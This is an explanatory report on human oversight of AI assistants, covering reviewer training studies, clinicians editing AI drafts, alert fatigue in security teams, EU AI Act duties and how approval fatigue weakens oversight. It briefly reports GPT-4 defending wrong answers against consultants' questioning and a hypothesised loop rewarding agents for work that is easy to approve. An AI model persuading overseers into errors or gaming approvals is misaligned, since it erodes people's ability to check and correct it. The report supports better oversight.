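The 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group compared trained and untrained people using the same assistant, GPT-4. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that 758 consultants took part. About half developed an idea for a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. The other half advised a fictitious company on which of its brands to invest in, a task the researchers had designed to mislead GPT-4. The spreadsheet for this task looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

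For each task, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a course of about 30 minutes. The two GPT-4 groups on the brand task totaled 244 consultants, so they are probably the same 244 as in the "persuasion bombing" study.

*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) describes the course. The course explained good practice, showed an example, and let the consultants try GPT-4 on a task they had just done without it. Those about to do the brand task also saw GPT-4 fail at a piece of reasoning, and the trainers warned them not to rely on it heavily.

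| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Brand task: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand task: rating for coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

The course slightly improved the consultants' work on the shoe task. On the brand task, the trained consultants finished soonest but were right least often. Their recommendations were rated the most coherent, so a manager who judged the course by reading them would probably have thought it had worked.

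Candelon and colleagues call the trained group's result considerably worse, but the 10.6-point gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point better to 22 points worse for the trained group. So the experiment is only weak evidence that the course did harm, but fairly good evidence that it didn't make consultants much better at rejecting GPT-4's wrong answer.

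The researchers wondered whether training had made the consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4, though they didn't test this. This is plausible because much of the half hour was about using GPT-4 well, and a general warning doesn't identify which answer is wrong. To find this error, a consultant had to read the interview notes closely. The trained group took less time, which is consistent with less checking, but they may simply have become quicker at prompting.

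A current model might well solve the brand case, and the experiment tested only one short course, given to junior consultants at one firm. The result is still a useful warning to a deployer that plans to treat its staff as qualified reviewers after a half-day prompting course.

### More suspicion or better judgment

Training can change how people feel about AI without improving their ability to spot its mistakes. After the 90-minute course and the test with GPT-4, physicians rated AI as more accurate and felt more confident about using it in their work. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played a language model being trained in an exercise. Afterward, they rated their own AI literacy higher than the 133 people in a control group rated theirs, but trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

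Training can raise an overseer's catch rate, the share of faulty drafts she flags, by lowering her trust in the assistant rather than improving her skill. Suppose a nurse reviews 100 drafts, 20 of them faulty. Before a course, she catches 7 of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags 4 sound ones. Afterwards, she catches 12. If she still wrongly flags 4, she has become better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones. If she now wrongly flags 30, she may just have become more suspicious of every draft. A course provider that reports only the catch rate would show the same improvement in both cases.

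Newer experiments on training and guidance have had limited success. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after training in prompting. For some participants, the training focused on the AI's tendency to agree with users. After training, the AI copied people's mistaken rankings less often, but errors still spread through the conversations. Learning to get better advice did not necessarily make participants better at recognising bad advice.

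In *Confirmation bias* (2025), some participants received a list of questions to investigate while they checked a language model's answers on specialised subjects. The list gave no overall benefit, and in the first round participants who had it did worse. The researchers suggest that the list may have distracted them from their own line of thought, or that its questions weren't very good. A checklist that someone else wrote could have the same effect on an expert.

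*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, found that the apparent benefit of training on participants' beliefs about AI disappeared when the researchers adjusted for where people had started. Trained participants' beliefs had seemed to improve more than the control group's, but some trained participants had started from a low point after a frustrating first task.

There seems to be no published trial that compares how many errors trained and untrained professionals catch, and how many false alarms they raise, when they review an assistant's drafts. The trial in Pakistan with planted errors doesn't allow that comparison, because everyone in it had training.

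### Practice at writing requirements

The evidence is better for specifications. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, randomly assigned 30 people with little prompting experience to one of two 40-minute courses. Half watched a video tutorial on techniques such as giving the model a role, then practised with ChatGPT. The others practised only stating requirements, and software gave them feedback on what they had left out or got wrong.

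In one exercise, participants had to describe a version of Tetris that they could play on the screen. If someone forgot to mention the title above the board, a chatbot asked what was there. If someone wrote only "use keys to move pieces", the software could produce a faulty game in which pieces also moved upwards. When participants stated a requirement correctly, they saw an expert's wording of it.

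Before and after the course, participants wrote prompts to reproduce other games and chatbots from examples. Their score was the average of the percentage of necessary requirements they stated correctly and the percentage of intended features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

| | Tutorial and ChatGPT | Practice with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before | 24.8% | 21.9% |
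| Gain in percentage points | 0.7 | 19.1 |
| People who adjusted requirements after seeing the output | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

The people who practised with requirements left out an average of 3.2, down from 5.6, but stated slightly more incorrectly (0.7, up from 0.5). This was probably a good trade, because missing requirements were associated with worse output, while incorrect ones had almost no relationship with it. Software that rewrites prompts raised the tutorial group's gain to only 7.3 points, still short of the practice group's, and it never added an unusual requirement such as crossing out the winning squares. When the researchers ran the same prompts on o3-mini, a stronger model, the practice group gained 23 points and the tutorial group gained 2.

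Even after the better course, the average score was only 41% and the highest was 63%. The final test also closely resembled the practice and came straight after it, so the study didn't measure how much people would remember a month later. The participants could see every requirement in the examples, while an expert has to recall hers from years of practice. But the exercise would be easy to adapt. The returns manager could give a new colleague 20 past refund decisions and ask for a rule that reproduces them all, then point out the cases it gets wrong.

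People may not apply what they learn in a course to the prompts they write at work. The teachers Xiao and colleagues followed mostly included the parts of a prompt that had a place in the platform's template. The course had also taught them to include worked examples, but the template had no place for these, and only 31% of prompts contained any. Although some chatbots may not have needed examples, the difference suggests that deployers should build what they teach into the form where people write their instructions.

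### What skilled users do differently

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, looked at how skilled users behave outside a classroom. They sampled about 27,000 conversations held on a free ChatGPT service between May 2023 and July 2025. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate each user's skill on a four-level scale, and several models to detect signs that the conversation had failed. The figures below leave out two large groups of unusual conversations.

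| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Worked with the AI step by step instead of just handing over the task | Under 1% | 93% |
| Average difficulty of the task, out of 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that were visible in the conversation | 12% | 59% |

Skilled users refined their requests and questioned the answers. They had more failures, partly because they attempted harder tasks, but were more likely to notice a failure and partly repair it. Less skilled users tended to accept answers that missed the point.

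Hidden failures occurred in 26% of skilled users' conversations, compared with 21% for the least skilled. Harder tasks probably explain some of the skilled users' higher rate. Their share of conversations with only hidden failures was lower, at about 14% compared with 21%, but that measure excludes conversations that also had visible failures.

The study is observational, so it can't show that teaching people to question answers would make them more successful. Some of the pattern follows from the definitions. The model counted refining a request as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of a lack of skill, and a failure is more likely to be visible if the user objects to it. Potts and Sudhof still found an association between skill and visible failures after adjusting for the length and difficulty of the conversation, but the adjustment doesn't remove the overlap between the two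 definitions. They also didn't measure whether users knew the subject, so a doctor who rarely uses ChatGPT could count as unskilled.

### What an overseer's course should practise

The evidence supports practice with feedback more than lectures about AI's limits. None of the exercises below has been shown to work for experts who oversee a deployed assistant, but each addresses a weakness that researchers have measured.

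| Exercise | Reason to include it | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Write a rule that reproduces past decisions, with feedback on what it misses | Ma and colleagues found that similar practice reduced omissions | Whether it helps experts in their own field |
| Try one conversation for each kind of misuse, edit the prompt, then repeat the conversation | The teachers in the study by Xiao and colleagues had not tried most of the misuse that followed | Whether it reduces failures after release |
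| Review drafts with seeded errors and learn immediately which ones slipped through | Frequent targets with feedback improved detection in visual search, though false alarms also rose | Whether it works for text |
| Settle a doubt by opening the source instead of asking the assistant | GPT-4 usually defended its answer when BCG consultants questioned it | Whether people keep doing this when they are busy |
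| Compare sets of outputs from before and after a change | Few physicians volunteered that a failing AI had become less reliable | Whether any training improves this |

A deployer with enough staff could test its own training course. It could train a randomly chosen half of its reviewers this month and the rest later, and give everyone the same drafts with seeded errors in between. For a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from a third to a half, the deployer would need to give each group about 130 chances to catch a seeded error, for example 13 people with ten errors each. It would need somewhat more in practice, because one careless reviewer can miss all ten. The deployer should also count false alarms and repeat the test after a few months, since people forget their training and long use of an assistant may weaken their ability to check it.

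## Time, authority and responsibility inside the organisation

A nurse who has just finished a good training course can probably recognise a wrong dose when she looks for one. But whether she looks depends partly on how many drafts her employer gives her to check, and whether anyone then fixes the assistant depends on who the employer allows to change its prompt.

### 141 tools at one organisation, three at another

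*AI Experiments Need Domain Experts. Here's How to Support Them* (Wiesenfeld, Karunakaran and Kellogg, 2026) describes a two-year field study of two US organisations that asked their domain experts to help build AI tools for the whole organisation. Experts at an academic medical centre, called NE Health in the paper, worked on discharge summaries that patients could understand, while those at a corporate law firm, called LegalCo, worked on legal research.

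LegalCo and NE Health both provided a secure test environment and some training. The experts then had to find out by trial and error what the AI could do reliably, review its outputs with colleagues in other departments, and adapt their work whenever the models changed, all on top of their normal jobs. MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the experts at LegalCo eventually dropped out, and that the firm ended up with three organisation-wide tools in use, compared with 141 at NE Health.

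People at LegalCo stopped doing the weekly testing, though hardly anyone refused to take part. Similarly, the teaching consultants in the InstructAI project found scoring so tedious that the developers took it over. Many LegalCo participants said their AI work was invisible in performance reviews and pay decisions.

NE Health's managers did four things differently:

- They kept teaching people after the initial course, through workshops and group prompt-writing events, and assigned technical experts to the most important projects.
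- They set up shared rubrics and forums, so that teams could judge outputs by the same standard.
- They screened projects for risk and helped experts connect the tools to existing systems.
- They made the work part of people's jobs and counted it towards evaluations, promotions and publications.

The researchers found no meaningful difference between the two organisations in technology, regulation or the suitability of the tasks. But a comparison of two organisations can't rule out other causes. Academic doctors already get credit for publishing about new methods, whereas corporate lawyers usually have to account for their hours to clients. The four practices were also used together, so it's unclear which mattered most. And the number of tools in use, 141, doesn't show how many faults they have. The study is good evidence that experts stop doing unrewarded work, which includes much of the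 testing and monitoring described in earlier sections, but it doesn't show that NE Health's experts caught more errors.

### Whether a draft saves any time

In NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026), Tim Burdick, a family doctor at Dartmouth Health, said patient messages can total roughly 500 a week and keep physicians like him working until 9:30 p.m. AI drafts are meant to reduce this work, but physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

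The study behind that warning estimated edits and did not time anyone. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, collected 146,000 conversations from a hospital's patient portal, but used nearly all of them to train models. The tests used a few hundred messages. For each one, a clinician wrote a reply, a model wrote a draft, and an LLM judge worked out what the clinician would have to delete from the draft and add to it. These are the results on a set of 100 partly synthetic messages:

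| Draft | Share of the draft worth keeping | Share of the clinician's reply that the draft covered | Estimated saving in edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models with a basic prompt | 12% | 31% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing good replies | 20% | 43% | 26% |
| Another clinician's reply | 26% | 25% | 24% |

With Gemini's drafts, a clinician who wanted exactly her own reply would delete four fifths of the text and write more than half of the reply herself. But the last row shows that a colleague's reply would need at least as much editing. Clinicians answer the same message in different ways, and a busy one may send a reply that she wouldn't have written. Real clinicians would therefore probably edit less than the estimate suggests.

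The comparison is more useful for showing what kind of edits the drafts needed. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the small models did so in 2% of theirs. The models proposed tests or treatment in 82% of drafts, compared with 19% of replies for clinicians. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft said the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant, which is the kind of correction that takes thought even when it is short.

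Burdick guesses that drafts will help substantially once physicians have to edit less than 30% of the text. He says colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on short messages.

NYU Tandon reports a modest time difference in live work at NYU Langone. The median response took 331 seconds when staff started from the draft, about 7% less than the 355 seconds it took when they started from scratch. But staff chose which drafts to use, and they may have picked the easier messages.

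Reading unused drafts also takes time. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message.

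Suppose a nurse sees 100 drafts, uses 19 of them, and takes 20 seconds to read each patient's message. The 19 drafts save her 24 seconds each, or about 8 minutes. If she also reads the other 81, she loses 27 seconds on each, or about 37 minutes. The researchers couldn't tell how many unused drafts people read, so the actual loss may be much smaller. But the nurse saves time overall only if she ignores most of the drafts she doesn't use.

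Other hospitals have found much the same. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians used the draft for 58% of replies and spent less time writing when they kept much of it, but they spent longer reading, which cancelled out the gain. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study at the University of California San Diego, found that drafts increased reading time and left reply time unchanged. The drafts may still be worth having, since physicians there valued them as a compassionate starting point. But a hospital shouldn't cut the time it allows for messages on the assumption that drafts save time.

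### Why reviewers skim

Suppose the nurse has 30 drafts to review and needs three minutes to check each one against the record. That takes 90 minutes, but she has only 30 in her shift for it. She can check ten drafts properly and leave 20 patients waiting, give each draft one minute, or stay late. If her manager counts only the replies she sends, one minute per draft looks like the best choice. Everyone can see a full inbox the same day, but a mistake she misses may not be found for weeks, if ever.

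Payment can reinforce this. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* notes that the US agency that runs Medicare has billing codes for patient messages, but only if they involve a medical decision and take more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days. A clinic therefore earns nothing extra when a nurse or doctor spends three minutes on a reply instead of one.

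*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends dropping targets that discourage scrutiny, such as those for volume of output, and assigning reviews to people who don't benefit from approval. It also suggests tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, which may indicate skimming. But it warns that this tracking is workplace surveillance, and that people can learn to satisfy the measure. A nurse who knows that her manager tracks review times could simply leave each draft open for longer. A check that uses seeded errors is harder to pass without reading the drafts.

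A deployer can also give reviewers more time per draft by producing fewer drafts. If NYU Langone's software could predict which messages need no reply, it could skip most of those 80%.

### What a banker's approval adds

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes an experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks. The experiment measured how a human reviewer changes the quality of AI advice and how the reviewer's involvement affects the people who receive it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues trained a conventional prediction model, not a language model, to predict which personal loans would default. Its predictions were right 73% of the time.

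In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans as possible investments for the bank's customers. They made a recommendation, saw the AI's risk rating, and then made a final recommendation. The researchers paid them ten euros for each correct answer among two chosen at random. The bankers considered the AI's rating but kept using their own judgment, and their final recommendations matched it 70% of the time.

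The bankers' final advice was three percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The study found no sign that the bankers improved on the AI's advice, but with 27 people it could easily have missed a small effect in either direction. The bankers spent about ten minutes on the whole task, or roughly a minute per loan across both rounds.

The researchers then gave real customers in the bank's branches money to invest and advice on how to invest it. They told some customers that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. The second group followed the advice more closely, especially for riskier loans. A third group received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker, and followed it about as closely as the second group did. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement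 made people more comfortable with the advice, rather than convincing them that it was more accurate.

The customers in this experiment ended up better off because the advice was good enough to follow. But this comfort doesn't depend on the advice being right. The researchers say that a human with the final say can reduce people's aversion to AI advice "for better or worse". If the same holds in a clinic, a patient will be more likely to follow a wrong reply from a nurse than the same reply from a machine, even if the nurse only skimmed it. A deployer that adds a reviewer without giving her time to review may therefore increase the harm from the errors she misses.

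### Reviewing alerts in bulk

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks, have long had to check more machine output than they can read carefully. Their software raises so many alerts, most of them false, that analysts often miss real ones. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, conducted between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners were security experts but not necessarily experts in machine learning, and one engineer who used language models daily admitted to not fully understanding them.

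Participants rated five risks of using language models, including fabrications and leaks of confidential data. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews. Participants mostly blamed people and working conditions rather than the technology, citing time pressure, exhaustion and a weaker sense of responsibility when a decision is shared with an AI. One manager predicted that people who find the model works well in daily life could start trusting it at work, until one day "they skip the review, because it's easier", and then skip it again. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check the output themselves.

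A majority wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms, because a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary check. This makes sense for a single alert but could backfire over a shift. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious to anyone who doesn't know the company's routines. An analyst who dismisses the same false alarm every night may also dismiss a real theft at the same hour.

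Participants were also unsure who would answer for a mistake. One chief security officer asked whether it would be the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor, and pointed out that a customer hit by ransomware would want accountability. Some teams partly address this with the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to approve a new response plan before anyone uses it, though the second approval helps only if that person reads the plan.

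The interviews record practitioners' beliefs, and nobody counted missed attacks. The volunteers may also have been unusually interested in language models. Still, their account fits the evidence from medicine, and their profession has dealt with alert fatigue for years.

### What European law asks of the deployer

The European participants in those interviews disagreed even about whether any rules applied to them. One was convinced that there were none at all, and another thought the rules would put a stop to automation. Three articles of the EU's AI Act matter most for oversight:

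| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers (the companies that supply AI systems) and deployers | In its original wording, measures to ensure that staff who use AI have sufficient AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, and override or stop the system | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
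| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Suitable people to oversee the system, monitoring during use, and a halt to use when there is reason to think the system presents a serious risk | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The 2027 date covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The 2028 date covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about refunds would normally be in neither group.

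The amendment also covered the AI literacy duty in Article 4. The European Commission's first draft, from November 2025, would have replaced that duty with a requirement for the Commission and national governments to encourage literacy training. Deployers should therefore read the amended article before relying on the original wording.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. The Act doesn't specify what this means for particular professions, although its preamble mentions AI literacy as part of competence. Nothing in the wording suggests that a recruiter must know how to train a model, but knowing her own field well is probably not enough.

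For a recruiter who oversees a tool that ranks job applicants, competence would include knowing which qualifications the job needs and knowing that the ranking may change with the order of the files, as it did in the résumé audit by Roy and colleagues. Training would mean practice with this tool's typical faults. Authority would mean that she can reject a shortlist without asking the manager who wants the post filled quickly, and can have the tool switched off while someone investigates a problem. Support would include time, access to the original résumés and logs, and an engineer who has to respond when she reports a fault.

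Authority is probably the easiest of these to leave out, because a job description can name someone as the overseer without giving her any power over the tool.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can realistically do it at every decision. A recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon may have all the authority she needs and still approve most of the ranking without reading it. Article 26 at least places the duty on the deployer rather than on her. Professionals can still be held responsible under the rules of their own field, as lawyers who filed invented citations were.

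### Does overseeing AI wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time. Their subject is agents that ask a person to approve some of their steps. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can review them, so people begin to approve without reading.
2. People who let the agent do the work get less practice at doing it themselves, and they lose the skill they need to notice when it goes wrong.
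3. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train later versions on them, which rewards agents for producing work that is easy to approve.
4. The person is therefore least able to step in when something rare and serious happens.

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine practice operators need to handle an emergency.

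The evidence is stronger for the first step than for the rest. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of "approval fatigue" among people who use agents, and a study in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. For the second step, the loss of skill, they cite research on reduced vigilance and critical thinking, and early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. Those findings concern writing rather than reviewing, and they don't show that anyone became worse at finding errors. A direct test would follow professionals for a year or two and measure how many seeded errors of the same kinds they catch over time, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no such study. They present the third step, the training loop, as a risk that has not yet been observed.

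One security analyst in the study by Thurner and colleagues also feared a generation of analysts who couldn't work without a language model, and asked how many people can still read a conventional map.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and asks for permission, so the user has to follow a whole plan as it unfolds. This argument is convincing for agents but less so for an assistant that drafts one reply at a time, since a draft is much closer to a search result.

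Some loss of skill among the nurses may be acceptable if the assistant improves quickly enough, since fewer faults may then get through in total. But a lower total is little reassurance if the remaining faults are the most dangerous ones, or if the assistant is unavailable for a day and the nurses have to write every reply themselves.

The strongest reply is that the loss depends on how employers arrange the work, so it isn't inevitable. Murray's *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance* makes this point about AI's effect on jobs in general. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree, since they propose remedies: regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

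Regular practice might take little time. If a nurse who sends 30 replies a day wrote three of them without an AI draft, she would spend an extra 72 seconds a day, based on NYU Langone's median times. Nobody has tested whether three replies a day are enough to maintain a nurse's skills.
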